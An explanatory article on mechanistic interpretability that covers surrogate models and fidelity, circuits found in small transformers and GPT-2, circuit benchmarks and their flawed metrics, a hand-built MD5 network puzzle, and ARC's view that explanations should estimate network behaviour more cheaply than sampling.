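# Explaining trained neural networks with circuits and surrogate models

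## Describing a trained network and building a surrogate for it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The numbers can stand for the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and such networks run today's chatbots, image recognisers and translation tools. A training program, rather than a person, produces a network's inner workings by adjusting the network a little at a time until its outputs on a large set of examples are right. The people who ran the training can copy the result and look at every number in it, but they usually cannot say how it works.

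Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how trained neural networks work. Some take the network apart and look for the pieces that do a particular job. Others build a second model that imitates the network but is easier to understand, and study that instead.

### Weights, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the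 field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write one standard block as W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Without the ReLU, the two rounds of multiplying and adding could be replaced by one, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

A very small network is enough to show most of what follows:

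y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂

The network has one neuron, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias, and a direct path that carries x₂ to the output. On the input (5, 2), the neuron computes 5 − 2 = 3, the ReLU leaves 3 unchanged, and adding 2 gives 5. On (2, 5), the neuron computes −3, the ReLU turns that into 0, and adding 5 gives 5. The network always returns exactly the larger of its two inputs, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses this identity to build networks for longer lists, and notes that x₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), so two more neurons can replace the direct path if the design doesn't allow one. Language models do have direct paths. In a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream.

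The weights in the example come from algebra, whereas training would search for them by trial. It starts from random weights, compares the output on an example with the right answer, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. This procedure is not biased towards tidy numbers, so it could just as well produce ½ ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + x₂, which has different weights but computes the same function. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, notes that weights are not canonical in general, because one can reorder the neurons, or scale a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down, without changing the network's behaviour.

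The little network's weights, 1, −1, 1 and 1, and its wiring describe it completely and exactly, and anyone can compute any output from them. But it is not obvious from the weights that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. To see this, a reader has to notice that the neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and that the output adds this excess back onto x₂. One neuron gives only two cases to check, on and off, but k neurons can give up to 2ᵏ patterns of on and off, which is too many to check one at a time even for modest k.

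This becomes hard sooner than one might expect. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to predict networks from their structure, trained a family of small networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that its researchers fully understand the network with 10 weights, which handles lists of two. In a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten, they identified several neurons that track running maxima by the same trick as the example above, but found most of the remaining neurons too densely connected to untangle this way. They do not consider this network understood, and it is far smaller than language models, which have billions of weights.

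### Running, predicting and explaining

People say that they "know what a network does" on the strength of quite different achievements.

One way to reproduce a network's output is to run the network. For example, running it on the input (5, 2) gives 5. Anyone with a copy can do this perfectly without knowing anything else about the network, and each run shows only the output for that input.

Another is to predict the network's outputs without running it. A ReLU never gives a negative number, so the example's output is never below x₂, whatever the inputs. The average output can be predicted too. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of x₂ is 1/2. Half the time x₁ is larger, and then it exceeds x₂ by 1/3 on average, so the neuron contributes 1/6 on average and the mean output is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The mean of a thousand runs on random pairs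 would typically miss this figure by about 0.007. ARC calls the 2/3 a mechanistic estimate because it is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from individual runs.

Explaining why a network produces an output takes more than predicting the output. The output on (5, 2) is 5 because the neuron computes the excess, 3, and the network adds it to 2. The sentence "the network returns the larger number" also predicts every output correctly, but it would be equally true of a network with entirely different internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between descriptive models, which capture a regularity, and mechanistic models, which show how the regularity arises from interacting parts and so indicate what would change if somebody interfered with a part. The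 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a similar standard, requiring a mechanistic explanation to name internal variables and causal pathways, predict new examples, and withstand tests by intervention. This is one of several proposals. The field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out.

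An account of a network can be useful for prediction without being understandable to people, or the reverse. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC aims for a formal account of a network's structure that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average behaviour. Such an account could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. For the 432-weight network, ARC can say what several of the neurons do but cannot yet use that to estimate the network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling.

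### Features, circuits and ablation

To explain a network in terms of its parts, one first has to decide what the parts are. In the example the choice is easy. The single neuron stands for "how far x₁ exceeds x₂", and a unit of a network's activity that stands for something is a feature. (The word is slippery. As Williams and colleagues note, researchers use it both for the thing inside the network and for the property of the input that the thing represents. Here it means the thing inside.)

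In large networks, a single neuron is often a poor choice of part because it may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Under this hypothesis, a feature is a direction in the network's activity, meaning a particular mix of activations.

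A small geometric example shows how that is possible. In a plane whose axes are two neurons, three features can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, while a reading along either of the others gives −½, which a ReLU sets to zero. Two neurons can therefore carry three features, but each neuron responds to at least two of them. This depends on few features being active at a time. If two are active together, each reads ½ instead of 1. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

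A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out, or is claimed to carry out, a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes as simulating a run of the model with a component disabled. Fixing the example neuron's activation at zero disables it, and the network becomes y = x₂. On (5, 2) the network now outputs 2, which is wrong, so the neuron matters for that input. On (2, 5) it still outputs 5, because the neuron's activation was already zero.

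Whether a circuit is faithful therefore depends on the inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if ablating every connection outside it doesn't change the network's performance on the task. If x₂ is the larger number in every pair in the task, the direct path alone passes this test, so the circuit leaves out the neuron, even though the network needs it when x₁ is larger.

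### Surrogates, fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

A surrogate model is a second model built to imitate a network, or part of one, and studied in its place. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes the task as finding, for a given network f, a simpler model M such that M(x) ≈ f(x). Classic surrogates are short lists of rules or small decision trees. Many recent surrogates, such as cross-layer transcoders, are larger than the part of the network they replace and are meant to be readable for reasons other than small size.

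Suppose we build a surrogate for the larger-of-two-numbers network using only inputs in which x₁ is larger: (5, 2), (9, 4) and (7, 1). The rule y = x₁ reproduces the network's output for all of them, and it is shorter than the original and easy to apply. Its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's on a given set of inputs, is perfect on this set and would stay perfect if we added a million more pairs of the same kind. But the rule fails when x₂ is larger. For example, given (2, 5), it outputs 2 while the network outputs 5.

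That input is off-distribution for the surrogate, meaning it is unlike the inputs used to fit it. Checking more inputs within the fitted range would not have revealed the fault, because y = x₁ matches the network everywhere in that range. A fidelity score therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes surrogates that match the original on a finite set of points from those that provably equal it on every input in the domain. The second guarantee is possible for some models, such as collections of decision trees, though finding the smallest equivalent tree is computationally very hard.

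Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate agrees with the network, and the network may be wrong. ARC's 10-weight network errs about once in 13,000 inputs. A hand-built version that never errs solves the task better but is a less faithful surrogate, because it disagrees with the network on those inputs. Conversely, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that some surrogates in regression tasks closely matched a network but predicted the real data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

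A surrogate can match a network's output on every input and still compute it by different steps. For example, half the sum of two numbers plus half the gap between them always equals the larger number, but the network computes the larger number another way. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely a surrogate's intermediate steps match the network's. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) measures it by disturbing the insides of both and comparing how they respond. In the example, forcing the neuron's activation from 3 to 4 on the input (5, 2) raises the network's output from 5 to 6. The surrogate y = x₁ gives the right answer on (5, 2), but it can't predict the effect of this change because nothing in it corresponds to the neuron's activation.

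Measurements on real language models suggest that the difference matters in practice. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well one language model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. For the median pair of models, one model's leaning between yes and no accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but its responses to the deletions accounted for only 45 per cent of the variation in the other's responses. The first figure is partly due to both models tending to get the answer right, and the agreement drops among questions that share a correct answer. The models diverge even on this weaker requirement than mechanistic faithfulness, since deleting a sentence tests what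 an answer depends on but not the steps that produce it.

An explanation drawn from a surrogate is first an explanation of the surrogate, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, and it applies to the original network only to the extent that the two work alike. Three questions remain in dispute: whether a surrogate that matches a network's outputs computes them by the same steps, whether it still matches them on inputs unlike those it was fitted to, and whether a large trained network has a short description at all and, if so, only one.

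## The view that a network's circuits explain and predict its outputs

The most direct way to explain a network is to study its weights and activations to find the procedure it follows. On this view, a network that has learned a task, rather than memorised examples, contains an algorithm that a person could write down and run by hand to predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from small networks trained on well-defined mathematical tasks.

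### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo P works like a clock, in that you subtract P if the total reaches P or more, so 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with P = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. It could not have memorised the answers to those unseen pairs, so it had to be computing them.

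Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The network then does the following:

1. Its first weights turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Its attention and neuron layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
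3. Its output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, so that w is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) on a circle, and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities in step 2 turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point for 8. It is also the point for 1, because seven steps make a full turn. The network therefore never has to check whether the total has passed 7. The scores for each answer are:

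| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but the margin is small and shrinks as P grows. With P = 113 and one frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 and the correct answer 1. Adding frequencies widens the margin because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer. The trained network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

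Any correct method of addition would match the network's outputs, so Nanda and colleagues had to check this one against the network's internals. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation. The network produces 113 final scores for each pair, about 1.4 million across all pairs, and a weighted sum of five cosine terms accounts for 95 per cent of their variation.

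The ablations are even more convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores significantly raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), while removing any other frequency did no harm. The output weights use ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting only those ten raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

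The halved loss is a slight problem for the explanation, however. If the network does better when reduced to the algorithm, the full network must also be doing something that the explanation leaves out. This hardly matters for most purposes, since the unexplained part is small and the network's answers are almost always right.

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect progress that was not visible in the network's outputs. They went back through the training run and measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers could not predict when such a jump would happen, though, and the analysis took much manual work.

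The same approach has worked on other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also relies on periodic features and trigonometric identities. Multiplication looked harder, because the network seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers relabelled the inputs by their exponents, they found the familiar addition circuit. Recognising the algorithm therefore required guessing the right coordinates first. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training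 settings can produce different circuits even for addition, so one cannot assume that the next network will use the same algorithm.

### Finding the indirect object

The best-known attempt to find an algorithm in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences that first mention Mary and John going to a store and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model assigns it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something close to listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left.

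Their circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the circuit uses 26, in seven groups:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Induction heads send the same signal by a different route. They depend on previous token heads, which mark each word with the word before it.
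- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John", mostly by its position and partly by the name itself.
- Three name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name mover heads copy the name if somebody disables the regular name movers.

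Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced what one head sends along a chosen path with what it sends when the sentence has three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the path mattered, and they next looked for the heads that feed into it. They also tested some of the proposed jobs separately. For example, when a name mover attends to a name, it puts that name among the five most likely outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

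Wang and colleagues scored the whole circuit by its logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and GPT-2 small's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 3.56 on average. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names, the difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87 per cent of it. They left the neuron layers in place throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all of those layers after the first are removed. The circuit therefore explains the attention heads but not the entire computation.

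A high score doesn't show that the account is complete. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they disabled all the name movers, but the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over. They therefore devised a stricter test, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference in favour of the right name.

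Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a successful prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John, the name already repeated, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. The circuit also doesn't explain why the model still gets three quarters of these sentences right.

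### What the 87 per cent depends on

Every ablation replaces an activation with something else, and there are several reasonable choices of replacement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit using different ablation methods. The score rose substantially when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they substituted activations from one other sentence instead of an average over many, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, which means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does. One of these was the combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit.

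The measured match between a circuit and its model also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 per cent, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues also found that the percentages for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still predict individual outputs poorly.

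Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Setting activations to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that make the network produce a name. Averaging activations over sentences with other names keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. They checked this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were not in doubt. Automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. So a circuit can be well defined, provided that researchers specify the task, including the ablation.

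### Circuit benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Both of these circuits took months of expert attention to one small model, and researchers have since turned to automatic methods and shared tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark covering indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models from GPT-2 small up to Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights. A method ranks a model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on up to all of them. At each size it computes

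f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. The benchmark then summarises f over all sizes in two ways. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

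*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries reached a CMD of 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, against 0.75 for random rankings. Scores for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 were as good or better. On the harder grade-school science questions, the best score was 0.18. These results are strong, but they are weaker evidence about small circuits than they seem, because a ranking whose circuits failed completely below 2 per cent of the connections and matched the model at every larger size would also score about 0.02.

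CPR has a worse problem, which is that it rewards circuits for overshooting, or favouring the right answer more strongly than the model does. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, yet Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Circuits can only reach scores like these by overshooting a great deal, a flaw that Arora and colleagues point out themselves. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that their own method did better than the leader's published circuits on CMD, which penalises overshooting. Removing their circuits also eliminated more of the behaviour and did less damage to other tasks.

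The backup heads still cause problems for automatic methods, most of which score parts one at a time. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small as a group, the effect was only 0.14, because the backups compensated. The backups themselves scored 0.74, so a ranking by these scores would place them above the name movers. Holding later heads at the values they had before the ablation prevents them from compensating. With this change, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

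Faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and checked which gave the model's own answers more often on new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic methods, the standard faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. When they built pairs by hand and replaced the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the score was wrong for 53 per cent of pairs on one task, which is no better than chance. They attribute these errors to ablation, because it gives the remaining parts signals they would never normally receive. However, the circuit that Wang and colleagues published gives the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99 per cent of new prompts, even though it recovers only part of the strength of the model's preference.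 The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits on six separate measures because no single one has proved reliable.

A circuit may also apply to fewer inputs than its name implies. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits for pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. Each circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. They also mixed two unrelated tasks in one dataset and found a single circuit that scored well on both. Most of its connections came from the circuit for one task or the other, so a faithful circuit can combine two separate mechanisms.

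All these scores measure where a behaviour happens, but researchers originally hoped to learn how it happens. MIB's second track comes closer to this. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model carries the one, as children learn to at school. To test this on 17 + 25, they found the part of the model's activity that best fits "carry a one" and replaced it with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time at the best layer. The unmodified model adds correctly 96 per cent of the time, so the schoolbook method is at most part of what it does.

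Famous circuits are also becoming less useful as tests now that researchers increasingly ask language models to explain networks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described the published answer when asked about the indirect-object circuit, so an agent that "finds" this circuit may simply remember it.

### From networks to programs

A person still has to work out what each part of a circuit does. Converting the network into explicit logic that runs on its own would remove that step. Recurrent networks suit this well because they read a sequence one item at a time and carry everything they need in a single list of activations, the hidden state. In the early 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others trained small recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, then extracted finite automata from them, which are machines with a fixed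 number of states and a rule for moving between states as they read each symbol. They divided the range of hidden activations into cells, treated each cell the network visited as a state, and recorded which state each symbol led to.

A network that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s might have a single hidden activation that is always near 0.1 or near 0.9. The activation's range can then be split into two cells, one around each value. Reading a 1 moves the activation to the other cell, reading a 0 leaves it in the same cell, and ending in the 0.9 cell means "odd". These rules can replace the network. But if the activation drifts slightly with every symbol, the rules will match the network on short strings and fail on long ones. Each extra neuron also multiplies the number of cells.

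Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated a modern version called MIPS. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights without reducing the network's accuracy. Next it looks for clusters in the hidden states and tries to read them as whole numbers or bits. For example, hidden values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. Finally, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that link inputs, hidden states and outputs, and writes them as a Python program.

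MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest. MIPS's 30 failures are more informative, because Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. In each failure, a network had a working procedure that MIPS could not turn into a program. These networks were also about as small as the search could make them.

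### A network that computes a hash

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are monthly challenges in which solvers receive a small trained network, including its weights, and try to recover its algorithm. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts how a university student called Alex solved a similar puzzle published by the trading firm. The network outputs 0 for almost every piece of text, including the sample input "vegetable dog". Solvers had to work out what the network does and ultimately find the text that makes it output something else.

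Alex noticed straight away that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had designed the network by hand. The last two layers were easy to read. They compare 16 whole numbers with 16 fixed targets, using the following expression for a number v and its target x:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one too large, it gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other whole number also gives 0. The last neuron adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

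The rest of the network, about 2,500 layers of weights, was much harder. Alex reduced about 2 million neurons to 75,000 by merging redundant ones, then used programs that search for inputs satisfying a set of logical constraints, but they found no solution. Alex made progress by thinking about the puzzle's designer, who must have chosen a function that is hard to run backwards. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any text into a short fingerprint. Alex compared the network's activations with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched.

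He went on to match the network's neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm. He also found a bug that the designers had not known about. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network miscalculates the length and produces the wrong hash. His account is a complete explanation by most standards, because it describes what the parts do and predicts the network's outputs even where they differ from what the designers intended.

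Understanding the network was not enough to find the input. Alex now knew the 16 numbers that the text had to hash to, but MD5 gives no practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown text, so he had to guess. The designers had left hints that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried every pair from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained the right pair. In principle, he could have fed the same pairs into the network without understanding it, but understanding it let him check each guess with far less computation. The hints kept the number of guesses manageable.

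This network is an extreme case, since its designers chose a function that resists inversion, and training might never produce anything like it. It does show that predicting a network's average output is different from predicting which input will be an exception. Anyone who knows that the network compares an MD5 hash with a fixed target can predict its average output almost perfectly, but still cannot tell which text matches. If hashes behave like random numbers, an arbitrary text matches with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, so the average is practically zero, and no feasible number of test runs could establish that figure.

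## The view that an explanation must predict more cheaply than sampling

Understanding the MD5 network gave an estimate that no feasible number of test runs could match. ARC uses this kind of advantage as its standard for explanations in general. In ARC's view, explaining a trained network means deducing an estimate of its performance from its weights, and the explanation is only as good as that estimate. The estimate has to compete with one made by sampling, that is, by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

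ARC sets such a demanding standard because the worst failures may be too rare to show up in tests. ARC gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than that estimate. The explanation therefore has to show from the network's structure that the conditions are independent.

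*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. One algorithm would run during training and record structure in the network as it forms. Another would use that record to estimate how often the network fails catastrophically. Further training would then reduce that estimate, even if no test had produced a catastrophic output.

### Squared error and surprise

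ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. The simpler one compares its squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. The average of N runs has a mean squared error of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single run's output. For the network that returns the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, σ² is 1/18, so sampling would typically take 5.6 million runs to get within 0.0001 of the true average. The algebra gives the exact average, 2/3, in a few operations.

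ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any amount of computation, there is a mechanistic procedure that estimates at least as well as sampling, provided that it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, or because the advice contains the answer. ARC therefore wants a method to match sampling on average over many networks, such as copies of one network with random noise added to the weights.

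The other test, surprise accounting, measures explanations in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. Suppose that a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. For somebody who knows nothing about the network, each answer had an even chance of being right, so the total surprise is 100 bits. If all 100 answers follow from the signs of 15 weights, each equally likely to have been positive or negative, the total falls to 15 bits. In general, the total is the surprise of everything that had to be checked for the explanation, plus any surprise that remains in the network's performance given the explanation.

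ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training that picks out one in 2⁴⁰ possible networks supplies 40 bits, which account for 40 bits of apparent luck. An explanation that relies on more luck than that is missing a reason for something. ARC regards this test as harder than the first and concentrates on the first.

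### A network with ten weights

The AlgZoo collection contains four families of networks, each trained on a different task. ARC illustrates both tests with three networks from the family it has studied longest, which finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of the three reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, which it updates after each number, and it ends with a score for each position. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which shows what the trained network is approximating:

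1. After reading x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀).
2. After reading x₁, they hold u = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v = ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
3. The first position scores u − v, the second scores v − u, and the higher score wins.

On (5, 2), the neurons hold 5 and 0, then 0 and 3. The scores are −3 and 3, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network's weights are slightly wrong. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's, which should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The plane of possible inputs is divided into six wedges that meet at the origin, according to which neurons are on. Within each wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that Δ always has the right sign. The line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, runs through the other two.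 Δ has the right sign throughout those two wedges only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from this difference:

1. The network changes its answer where Δ = 0, which is where x₁/x₀ = a₀/a₁. This is a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048.
2. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian.
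3. The network errs only in the thin sliver between this line and x₀ = x₁. There is one sliver in each of the two wedges, and together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian.
4. The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, or Gaussian, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. A full turn is 2π radians, which makes the error rate 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to estimate it to within 10 per cent.

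For the surprise count, ARC lists what it had to check along the way:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

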